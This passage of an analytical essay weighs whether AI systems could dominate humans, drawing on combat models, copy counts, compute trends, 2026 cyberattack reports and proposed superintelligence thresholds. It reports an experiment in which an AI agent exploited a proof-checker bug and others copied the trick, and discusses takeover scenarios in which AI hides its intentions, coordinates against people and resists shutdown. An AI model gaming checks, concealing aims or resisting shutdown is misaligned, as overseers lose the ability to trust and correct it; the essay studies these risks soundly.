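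Under this square law, each of the 100 soldiers must be 100 times as effective as each of the 1,000. Each has ten enemies shooting at them, so each survives about a tenth as long as in a duel and must put ten enemies out of action in that time. If all the soldiers were equally effective, the larger army would destroy the smaller one and lose only about five soldiers, compared with 100 under the linear law.

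The choice between the square and linear laws also affects Kokotajlo's estimate that disease reduced the American empires' strength by at most about 90%. Under the square law, an army that loses 90% of its soldiers loses 99% of its strength. But much of the fighting was hand to hand, so the linear law is more suitable.

A clever commander can sometimes reduce the effect of the square law by fighting a larger force in parts. If the 100 soldiers fight the 1,000 as ten groups of 100, one after another, they need to be only ten times as effective, because the squares of the ten groups add up to a tenth of the square of 1,000. The larger side has its full advantage only if its members act together, so for humans facing AI, coordination between countries and companies is as important as their total resources.

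The battlefield can have a similar effect. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* tested this in the video game *Age of Empires II* and with real ants, and found that small armies of strong fighters did better against large armies of weak ones when the surroundings were complex. *Ant warfare*, by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, explains that tunnels and rough ground make it harder for a large army to surround its opponents. A better thinker could therefore gain a lot from choosing where to fight, even if its fighters were no better.

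None of these models shows how much intelligence it takes to become ten or 100 times as effective. That depends on the kind of contest. A small computer would be enough to win a contest of fast calculation, but no amount of intelligence might be enough to win a fistfight. The models also treat effectiveness as fixed, whereas a side that learns during a long conflict may become more effective.

### Where games mislead

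Chess players know every legal move, and the rules don't change. Outside games, far more actions are possible, and a more intelligent AI system could gain an advantage by finding ones its opponents had never considered. But governments can change laws, close markets or seize property when they start to lose, which favours those who already hold power.

Both chess players can also see the whole board, which lets Leela calculate many moves ahead. An AI system planning a conflict would have to guess what its opponents knew and how they would react, and small errors could ruin a long plan. Hidden information therefore makes calculation less useful, but could still help an AI system that was better at finding things out or at keeping its own intentions secret.

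In chess, each player also knows who the opponent is from the first move. titotal imagines people discovering a hostile AI system early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers. One reader replied that discovering it would itself be a contest of intelligence. If the AI system could avoid suspicion, people might not use their greater resources against it until it was too late. But staying hidden would limit how quickly it could gain money or computers, since rapid gains could attract attention.

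The most important reason odds chess underestimates the advantage of a better thinker is probably that pieces can't change sides and players can't pay each other for help. Cortés and Clive found that people can do both, so an AI system that began with very little could gain resources through trade or persuasion. People could also recruit AI systems, though. A human in an odds match can't consult a program, but titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control, backed by more resources, might defeat a more intelligent one.

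In a real conflict, unlike in chess, better thinking might produce a new weapon that made the other side's numbers irrelevant, as guns sometimes did. But inventions usually require experiments, materials and factories, so people who controlled these could slow an AI system down or copy what it built.

Finally, chess players can play again after losing. titotal needed about 50 games to win with an extra rook, and Leela's developers could test it in thousands of games against imitation humans. An AI system could rehearse a conflict only in simulations, which might not match how real governments and armies behave. People would have no practice against such an opponent either. Xiong needed a second day, but people who permanently lost control could not try again.

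## Could AI systems dominate by number and speed alone?

AI systems no more intelligent than people might dominate by being more numerous or faster. A company that has trained one system can run thousands of copies of it, and AI systems could all act at once, unlike chess players voting on a single move.

### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that developing a large AI model takes far more computing than running it. He imagines a model that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second, figures he adapts from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Whoever trained the model could then use the same amount of computing to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year.

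That many copies would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and more than 5% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might be as skilled as a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and their research could let each computer run more copies. Karnofsky thinks there could quickly be billions of them, with an economy at least as big as the human one.

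He understates their numbers in one respect, because a copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. At that rate, 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees. But the result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If each needed 10^16 calculations per second, the same computing power would run only about 3 million copies, which is closer to Walmart's two million employees than to the world's workforce.

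Karnofsky also assumes that the copies work together against people, and that they get computers, money and equipment that people can't take away. He takes the shared aim as a premise and doesn't defend it in this essay. He expects people to provide most of the resources, because AI will be profitable enough to use throughout the economy. People could still switch off the servers. He thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find a way to protect itself, but this is a guess, because no such conflict has happened.

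Karnofsky responds to the common objection that no one AI system could defeat the rest because rival companies and governments would all have AI. He argues that this doesn't help if the AI systems all side with one another, because what matters is the total strength of AI compared with that of humans. His argument depends entirely on the AI systems sharing an aim. If two-thirds of the 300 million copies kept working for people, the other 100 million would face 200 million equally able opponents, as well as the people themselves.

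An exact copy has the same goals as the original, so copies of one model could agree more easily than people do. The developers would have 300 million reliable workers if they got those goals right, but every copy would have the same fault if they didn't.

Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues had a group of AI agents prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. But several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The cheating spread quickly but not to every agent, whereas in Karnofsky's scenario most AI systems would have to join in.

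### Whose goals does the work serve?

Grace thinks the outcome probably depends on total cognitive labour, meaning all the thinking AI systems do between them. If together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world. If they were as capable as a million present-day human civilisations, they probably could. She complains that people making the usual arguments for expecting an AI takeover don't say where AI would fall between these extremes.

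Only some of this labour would go towards gaining power. Suppose AI systems did a fifth of the world's thinking and spent 1% of it on aims of their own and the rest on reports and software that people had asked for. People could match that effort with 0.25% of their own thinking. If the same AI systems all worked full time on taking over, people would have to spend 25% of their thinking on stopping them.

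Grace's example of the Manhattan Project, which had a hundred thousand workers, is evidence against a takeover by a few brilliant AI systems, but not against Karnofsky's scenario, whose 300 million copies would be enough to staff 3,000 such projects. However, most people on the Manhattan Project built or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Software could have replaced the physicists and many of the clerks, but the rest of the work would have required robots or people willing to help.

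### Advantages of being digital

A workforce of AI systems would differ from a human one in more than size. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve:

- **Input and output:** an AI system can take in several books in seconds.
- **Thinking speed:** more computing lets it work through steps faster, or work on more of them side by side.
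- **Memory:** it can keep far more in mind at once, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- **Hardware:** it can move to a different computer, including a better one.
- **Copying:** its owner can duplicate everything it has learned, then pause or restart the copies as needed.
- **Shared learning:** copies can pool their experience directly, though a record of what another system did isn't always enough to learn how to make its decisions.

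AI systems can be copied, so their number can grow very quickly. The number of human researchers needed to keep computer chips improving at their historical rate has grown about 18-fold since the 1970s, and each of them took years to train. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

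Large human organisations also lose a lot of time to communication, which is one reason they have layers of managers. An AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. But human groups also benefit from having members who know different things, and it is still unclear how far copies of one model can benefit in this way. A million copies could all make the same mistake, as thousands of the voters playing against Carlsen did.

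Despite these doubts, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to dispute that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

### Ten billion times as much in a decade?

The number of copies that people could run depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same hardware. Together these give

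1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10 times a year, or 10 billion times in a decade. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, there could then be more copies than there are people.

Newer figures in the same report suggest that this is too low for recent years. One estimate has algorithms improving about sixfold a year, which would raise the total to 22.5. Prices provide another check. Since 2023, the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year according to Gundlach and colleagues, and by a factor of 13 a year according to Emberson and Roodman. These declines already reflect better hardware and algorithms, so only the growth in spending still has to be included. Spending 2.5 times as much each year would buy 12.5 to 32.5 times as much work. But part of the decline comes from companies undercutting one another, which doesn't add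 computing power.

These growth rates can't all last for a decade. If spending began at $100 billion a year and multiplied by 2.5 every year, it would reach about $950 trillion a year after ten years, roughly eight times what the world now produces annually.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| The same, with algorithms improving six times a year | 22.5 times | 33 trillion times |
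| Spending stops growing | 4 times | 1 million times |

The bottom row is Genewein and colleagues' cautious estimate of how fast the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work falls. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This row is also the best guide to how many copies could run, because the sixfold figure for algorithms measures the fall in training costs, and running costs have fallen more slowly.

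A million times as many copies of today's models would be an enormous workforce. But each copy of a more advanced model may need much more computing power, and older models that need less might be useless in a contest. Companies may also use much of the new computing power to develop AI rather than run it.

### Why a million copies don't do a million times the work

Some jobs divide perfectly. A million copies could translate a million letters in the time that one copy takes to translate one. Research doesn't divide so well, because people working side by side often try the same ideas, and some steps can't start until others have finished. Economists often describe this with an exponent, λ (lambda):

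useful research effort = (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, a million researchers do a million times as much useful work as one. If it is 0.5, they do only a thousand times as much, because the square root of a million is a thousand.

| Exponent λ | Gain from a million copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.75 | about 32,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times |
| 0.3 | about 63 times |

Published values of the exponent vary widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use 0.75. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary AI companies of different sizes, using an exponent of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. With these exponents, growing fivefold from 800 employees makes a company about 3.1 times as productive, and growing a further fiftyfold multiplies its productivity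 by only about 3.2.

These values are assumptions more than measurements. Nobody has seen a research team of a million, and an exponent that fits a few thousand people could be badly wrong for AI systems that share everything they learn. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly criticizes forecasts that assume each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. How soon progress takes off also depends on how quickly people find ways to use more researchers at once. For example, an accurate simulator could let engineers test a thousand engine designs in parallel, when they might otherwise have to build an engine, see what breaks and try again.

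Diminishing returns apply to humans too, so they don't simply favour humans. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would face about 5 billion people of working age, who outnumber them nearly 17 to one. If λ is 0.5 for both sides, people would have a research advantage of only about four to one. If each copy thought ten times as fast as a person, with nothing else slowing it down, the copies would instead have an advantage of about 2.5 to one. When λ is 0.5, making every copy ten times as fast has the same effect as having 100 times as many copies.

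Running more copies of an AI may not help at all if none of them can have the necessary idea. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a language model on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that the model could work out general relativity, and a million copies of it might do no better. AI's recent success with famous mathematical problems shows that models can go well beyond what people have written down, but mathematics, unlike physics, doesn't require discovering what the physical world is like.

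### Waiting for the experiment

Faster thinking saves little time when thinking is a small part of the work. Suppose a chemist spends a day planning an experiment that takes another day to run. An AI system that thinks 100 times as fast plans it in about 15 minutes, but the experiment still takes a day, so the work goes only about twice as fast. Thinking a million times as fast would hardly shorten it further.

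The same limit applies if AI can't do every part of a job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do. If those tasks took up a tenth of a project's time and everything else became instantaneous, the project would be at most ten times as fast.

Research on AI also needs computing power for experiments, and the copies would compete for it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu treat research as a combination of experiments and thinking. In their model, σ (sigma) measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is low, each additional researcher adds little without more experiments. The table shows the results of a simple version that weights both inputs equally, if the number of researchers rises a millionfold and the computing power for experiments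 stays the same.

| Ease of replacement, σ | Gain in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 250,000 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | about 2 times |

Any duplication of work would reduce these gains further. Forecasts of AI progress disagree so much because a small change in σ can matter more than any plausible change in the number of copies, as the difference between 250,000 and 2 shows. The research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, and they also discussed computing power as a bottleneck and how greater efficiency might get around it. For example, a better researcher may need fewer experiments, but that is an advantage in quality, not in number or speed.

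Discoveries also tend to get harder as a field advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse include this in a standard formula:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so each doubling in the level of technology makes further growth about five times as hard. They suppose that, once AI matches human research effort, the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about 10 million-fold in total. Technology ends up only about 50 times as advanced, but that is still more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate, which might well be enough to dominate anyone who didn't share in it.

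AI research could speed up if each improvement helped produce the next. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* represents this feedback with a number, *r*, which depends on how quickly discoveries get harder and how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, and even then it slows as software approaches the limits of efficiency.

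Physical work is harder to scale up or speed up than software. Copying software takes no raw materials, but every additional robot needs metal, motors and a factory to build it. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions take a certain time and heavy objects can move only so fast, however quickly anyone thinks. Even adding more AI systems would depend on slow physical processes, because new chips have to be made in factories. Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength in battle grows with the square of its numbers, but this applies only to fighters who can take part, which excludes AI copies without robots.

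### Cyberattacks in 2026

Computer attacks avoid most of these limits. An attacker can target thousands of organisations at once, the attempts don't depend on one another, and a failed attempt sets the attacker back very little. If large numbers and high speed are enough to give AI an advantage anywhere, they should be enough in computer attacks.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It found that the agents worked faster than human attackers without such tools, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and were cheap to run in large numbers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the agents exploited no new weaknesses and had no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent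 nearly everything it had seen.

In these attacks, speed and numbers did real damage where organisations had been careless and much less where they had been careful. Similarly, a burglar with 10,000 assistants could find every unlocked door in a city in one night, but a good lock would stop them all. The agents were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may not be. People launched these attacks for their own purposes, so the attacks show what cheap copies can do for an attacker but don't show whether AI systems would combine against humans.

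Defenders can run many copies of AI systems too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported early in November that developers of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, as AI helped people find and repair them faster than ever. But an NCSC official quoted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that attackers can use AI more freely, and expects attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace. Attackers may therefore benefit more than defenders, at least for a time, even if both have equal access to AI.

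The NCSC's reassurance about good practice may also soon be out of date. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. AISI had disabled their safeguards, so the public versions might not do the same. That month, the NCSC published a post on the recent progress titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

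An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at the same test. Running more copies of it would help only if each had some chance of success. If that chance were one in 1,000 per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

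## What thresholds have been proposed?

The number of copies of an AI system can't serve as a threshold on its own, because the abilities of each copy matter too. Several researchers have tried to describe how capable an AI system would have to be to gain a decisive advantage or count as superintelligent. They differ in what they measure, whom they compare the AI with, how large a gap they require and what they expect to happen once an AI reaches it.

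### Strong superiority on one or two dimensions

Yudkowsky and Soares propose the lowest threshold. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that AI might gain a decisive advantage even if it is strongly superior to humans on only one or two dimensions. It might think better than people, or just think faster, or make copies of itself that share what they learn. They don't specify how large the advantage on those dimensions would have to be.

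Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how large AI's speed advantage could be. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Suppose it takes 1,000 transistor steps in sequence to do the work of one firing. A chip that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million successive firings each second, 10,000 times a neuron's rate. They offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not a forecast.

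An AI system that thinks about 10,000 times faster than a human could do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes, though it would still have to wait for experiments. An advantage in a single dimension, such as speed, can be enough to dominate humans only if the contest depends on that dimension.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that even small advantages can compound extremely quickly, though the speed depends on the growth rate. If an AI system's wealth grew 1% a month faster than everyone else's, its wealth relative to theirs would take about 19 years to rise tenfold, which would give people a long time to notice. At 10% a month faster, the same rise would take about two years.

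### Better at strategy than the best human groups

In *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), the blogger benwr proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which could outdo even the most capable human groups at making and carrying out strategies in the real world. benwr argues that the usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence, include many abilities that don't matter for control. For example, an AI system that can't solve a Rubik's Cube could pay somebody to do it.

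benwr thinks the skills that matter are those that successful chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have. They include predicting what people and groups will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and carrying out plans over several years while gathering resources and adjusting to events. benwr expects existential risk from AI to begin only once agents reach human level at these skills, or soon after. Once a strategically superhuman agent exists, people would be more like pawns than players, unless its goals were compatible with theirs or they could enforce limits on its capabilities.

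This threshold is more directly related to power than most, and it compares AI with groups instead of individuals. But benwr concedes that it is as vague as other milestones, and there is no standard test of statesmanship.

One commenter objected that the best human groups will have AI tools too, so if those groups keep improving, AI might never cross the threshold, however powerful it becomes. benwr agrees that the threshold moves and that people could in principle stay ahead of AI, but doesn't rely on this because AI systems could use most of the same improvements. The exceptions would be changes to people themselves, such as brain implants.

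Another commenter pointed out that an agent running on a laptop with hardly any money would presumably achieve little. benwr replied that such an agent wouldn't count as strategically superhuman, because strategic action depends on the situation. To count, an agent must also have the resources to rival the most capable human groups.

That reply answers the objection but changes what the threshold measures. An agent that has enough resources to outdo the best human groups, and uses resources better than those groups do, is already very powerful, so the claim that it would endanger people is nearly true by definition. The reply leaves open how good at strategy the agent on the laptop would have to be to acquire those resources. The second commenter guessed that an AI system with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage", which is far short of dominance.

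### Twice the gap between the median and the best

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, describes superintelligence by comparing the AI's lead over the best human with the best human's lead over the median human. Unlike "twice as intelligent", a ratio between two gaps doesn't require a scale with a true zero. For example, a rise from 20°C to 40°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

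*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" partly by its lead over the best human researcher at a company, measured in doublings of skill. Suppose the best researcher is four times as skilled as the median one, a lead of two doublings. The AI would need twice as many doublings over the best researcher, making it 16 times as skilled as the best and 64 times as skilled as the median. The company would also have to be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it had human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best human.

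Four is a realistic figure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) estimates that the best researchers have about four times the research taste of the median. It also mentions a preliminary finding that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on research tasks with verifiable results. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the later Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, which is a little over one doubling. Their measure is narrower than what Kokotajlo and Lifland had in mind.

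The current wording comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the team published in December 2025. It has two levels for general ability:

- A **top-human-expert-dominating AI** matches or beats the leading human experts at almost every cognitive task.
- An **artificial superintelligence** is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

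The team now measures the gap in standard deviations instead of doublings, and no longer requires 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligence would have to be 10 standard deviations above the best person, or 15 above the median.

The threshold depends on who counts as a professional. If few able people enter a profession, its median is low and the best person is far above it, which raises the threshold for AI. The AI Futures Project therefore imagines training everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, to do the job, and uses the median of that group.

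The team also describes a practical test. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, an AI system should be able to do 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. To count as a superintelligence, it would have to do them at the level described above. A system that passed would have enormous economic value, but the team uses these levels to forecast the speed of AI progress and doesn't claim that AI would take control on reaching one of them. In August 2026, the team estimated that progress since the scenario appeared had been 70% to 90% as fast as predicted.

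### Tens of thousands of experts and ten years

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with tens of thousands of coordinated experts who have 2010 technology and ten years to work on one problem. They compare the group to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and an AI system that had to be ten times as fast would have one year to do better.

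Fixing the technology at its 2010 level keeps the threshold from rising over time. It also stops the experts from building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer, since Genewein and colleagues think ten years would not be enough to build one with that technology. The comparison must remain hypothetical because nobody can assemble 20,000 experts and restrict them to 2010 technology.

A stricter proposed threshold is "human obsolescence", the point at which adding a large group of people to an AI system no longer improves the results. Chess programs have roughly reached it.

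Genewein and colleagues rejected this definition for two reasons. The bar could be much higher, since people with good AI tools might still contribute long after AI had overtaken the experts of 2010. The definition also makes it easy to conclude that people would no longer matter, although someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

Each of these definitions describes superintelligence, not dominance. The experts in the comparison only try to solve the problem. They don't cut off the AI system's electricity, seize its money or change the law, and a system could outperform them while doing exactly what its owner asked. AI could also become dominant without meeting any of these definitions, for example through the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI systems only have to be better value than human workers.

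### What ten times more effective compute buys

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how fast AI might improve beyond top experts once it matches them. Better algorithms can make AI systems cheaper to run, which allows more copies, or make each one faster or more skilled. Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold rise in effective compute could allow three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession. The table extends these figures to larger rises.

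| Rise in effective compute | Number of copies | Speed of each copy | Gain in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times | 1.25 times | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 1,000 times | 27 times | about 2 times | 3.6 standard deviations |
| 1 million times | about 730 times | about 3.8 times | 7.2 standard deviations |

Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would rise a millionfold in the first year after AI could do all of a leading company's AI research, if the company went as fast as possible. He imagines the company starting with 20,000 AI copies working 50 times as fast as a person, the equivalent of a million researchers nearly as good as the best humans. Only a factor of five in that speedup comes from faster thinking, and most of the rest comes from working around the clock, coordinating better and using cheaper, faster models for some of the work.

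Even this starting workforce would do a million years of human work in one year, five times what Genewein and colleagues' group of 20,000 experts would do in ten years. AI systems could therefore outperform that group on problems that mainly need more labour, even if no copy is better than the best human.

After the millionfold rise in effective compute, about 20 million copies would each work 200 times as fast as a person, the equivalent of 4 billion workers. Each copy would be about 6 standard deviations above the best human in a typical research field, or 11 above the median in a profession of two million. Effective compute would have to rise roughly another 2,000-fold to reach the 15 standard deviations above the median that the AI Futures Project's definition implies.

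Greenblatt bases the figure for skill partly on exams. GPT-4 scored about 1 standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, which performed about as well as a model trained with 10 to 30 times less computing than GPT-4. Later OpenAI models improved by similar amounts in programming and mathematics contests. Other comparisons imply larger gains for each tenfold increase in computing. The relationship between brain size and IQ in humans suggests perhaps 2 to 6 standard deviations, and the training of a Go program suggests 2 to 4.

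These figures measure gains within the human range, so they may not apply above it. Greenblatt also tried measuring skill by rank, with each tenfold improvement in computing making an AI system's rank in its profession 20 times better. After a millionfold improvement, a typical copy would be like the best person from a million Earths. A literal reading of 11 standard deviations would instead make it like the best person from more than 10^21 Earths. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how to extend a human scale past the best human.

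Even an unlimited number of Earths might not produce anyone 11 or 15 standard deviations above the median. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably runs out at 7 to 9, because a human brain can be only so good. He suggests treating higher figures as an extension of whatever makes some people better than others, which is reasonable but can't be checked against people.

Greenblatt concludes that his 4 billion worker-equivalents would far outcompete the whole world at cognitive tasks. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that within a year they could bring technological change as dramatic as building things atom by atom. Whether that output would amount to dominance depends on whose orders the AI systems followed. He also warns that in some fields, being 6 standard deviations better than the best human might not make much difference.

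### Does long-term planning reward more intelligence?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), think that running a company or a country is one of those fields. They accept that AI will far surpass people at much technical work. But most of that work has short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, and others can judge the result on its own merits. Leaders must choose strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until years later.

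An AI system trying to take over would need long-term goals. Barak and Edelman argue that it would have to beat future humans aided by AI systems that have only short-term goals, rather than humans as they are today. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The AI firm would gain a decisive advantage only if an AI chief executive were much better than a human one.

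They doubt this because they expect economies and politics, where huge numbers of people react to one another, to be as hard to predict far ahead as the weather. Beyond a certain time horizon, a chief executive who could think through a million possible futures would have little advantage over one who followed sensible rules.

They also cite Swedish test scores, in which doctors did better than politicians and the heads of large companies. They argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about 3 standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about AI, because leaders also need experience and abilities that the tests didn't measure, and the scores don't cover minds well outside the human range.

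A better argument is that people can use ideas they couldn't have invented, as long as the ideas can be explained to them. It took scientists thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. Similarly, a human chief executive could follow an AI adviser's suggestion to sell a product at a loss if the adviser explained that this might win market share. An AI chief executive would be more valuable than a human with an AI adviser only if it found strategies it couldn't explain in this way, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because of thousands of possible continuations. Barak and Edelman think such strategies would seldom work in the real world, and that company boards wouldn't follow them blindly.

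#### Replies

Critics replied that unpredictability doesn't affect every long-term plan. Wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time, unlike the weather, which returns to its seasonal average. An AI system doesn't need to know what the world will look like in ten years to know that money, computers and allies will be useful then. But people know this too, so the AI system would have to be better than people at acquiring them.

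Another critic asked whether Amazon would do no better if its founder, Jeff Bezos, could read a hundred times as much about what was happening in the company. Much of a leader's job is dealing with the present, and more information should help with that. AI advisers could summarise this information for a human leader, but the more they filtered and recommended, the less of the strategy would be the human's own.

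A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* objected that Barak and Edelman had considered only one reason powerful AI might have long-term goals, namely that people want help with long-term plans. AI systems might also acquire such goals by accident during training and perform well to keep them. If so, people might mistake these systems for short-term tools, and the human-led firm's engineers and advisers might have aims of their own.

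#### Evidence since 2022

In work that people can check, AI has improved roughly as Barak and Edelman expected. It has proved hundreds of mathematical results, and Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI helped translate into another programming language in under two weeks. In forecasting, where chance matters more, AI has only matched the best humans.

One of their technical arguments now looks weaker. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful actions, had achieved little outside games and simple settings. They argued that long plans would be especially hard to learn. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a plan of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, but one of 1,000 steps succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the system hardly ever gets a reward to learn from. OpenAI has since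 used reinforcement learning to make large gains in programming and mathematics. But a computer can quickly check answers to those tasks, so this doesn't show that AI can learn to run a country in the same way.

A contest between two real firms would be a more direct test. It would take years, and if Barak and Edelman are right about how unpredictable business is, luck would decide many of the results, so researchers would need many firms on each side to detect anything but a huge advantage.

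### Why the proposals disagree

The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | What it measures | Compared with | Size of the gap | What is said to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Any one or two dimensions, such as speed | Humans in general | "Strongly superior" | Possibly a decisive advantage |
| benwr | Real-world strategic action | The best human groups | Any lead, with the resources to use it | People lose control unless the AI's goals are compatible or its capabilities are limited |
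| AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best humans | Twice their lead over the median professional | The AI counts as superintelligent |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Better results, perhaps ten times as fast | The AI counts as superintelligent |
| Greenblatt | Number, speed and skill of AI workers | The whole world's cognitive work | 4 billion worker-equivalents, each about 6 standard deviations above the best human | AI far outcompetes the world at cognitive tasks |
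| Barak and Edelman | Long-term planning | Future people with short-term AI | Enough to outweigh those people's tools, which they doubt AI will achieve | Humans can still compete |

The proposals disagree partly about which humans AI would have to outperform. Suppose an AI system solves problems ten times as fast as experts with 2010 technology, but AI tools have made today's experts 20 times as fast as they were then. The system could meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for speed and still be half as fast as the people it faced. Barak and Edelman's comparison is more relevant to dominance because it includes those tools, though it assumes the tools do what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar assumption when they compare AI with people who can use AI.

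Researchers also disagree about how far AI could surpass humans. Barak and Edelman see little room above human level in long-term strategy, while Greenblatt expects plenty in most fields that depend on thinking. He suggests estimating this room by comparing people who are good at a job with the very best. In AI research, the best people are far more valuable than the median researcher, so there is no sign of a ceiling yet. The same comparison is harder for heads of government, who face different problems and have different amounts of luck. Even if strategy has a low ceiling, an AI system might reach its goals another way, such as by inventing something valuable.

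The proposals also give AI very different starting resources. The AI Futures Project's test provides the resources of a large technology company, and benwr counts only agents that already have enough resources to rival the best human groups. Genewein and colleagues leave resources out because they are defining intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify any starting resources, and their example, the conquistadors, had many local allies. The threshold for an AI system that already runs a large company can't be the same as for one that has to acquire a company first.

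Greenblatt adds up the work of all copies of an AI, and Genewein and colleagues allow millions of copies to count as one superintelligence. Combining copies makes sense when measuring output, but in a struggle for power, as in Karnofsky's scenario, any copies that stayed loyal to people would have to be counted on the human side.

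## Can general intelligence be defined mathematically?

Several of the proposed thresholds measure AI's lead over humans in standard deviations of human ability, a unit that has no clear meaning above the level of the best human. A mathematical definition could avoid this problem by not referring to humans. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed averaging an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently an agent learns new skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how unlikely an agent's results would be by chance.

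To show how large an advantage AI needs, a score of this kind would have to help predict which of two agents would win a competition for the same resources.

### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions of intelligence by psychologists and took from them a common idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula. An agent, which could be a program or a person, takes an action. The environment responds with an observation and a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. A tester can set any goal by choosing what to reward, much as a trainer gives a dog a treat for rolling over. The agent's score is

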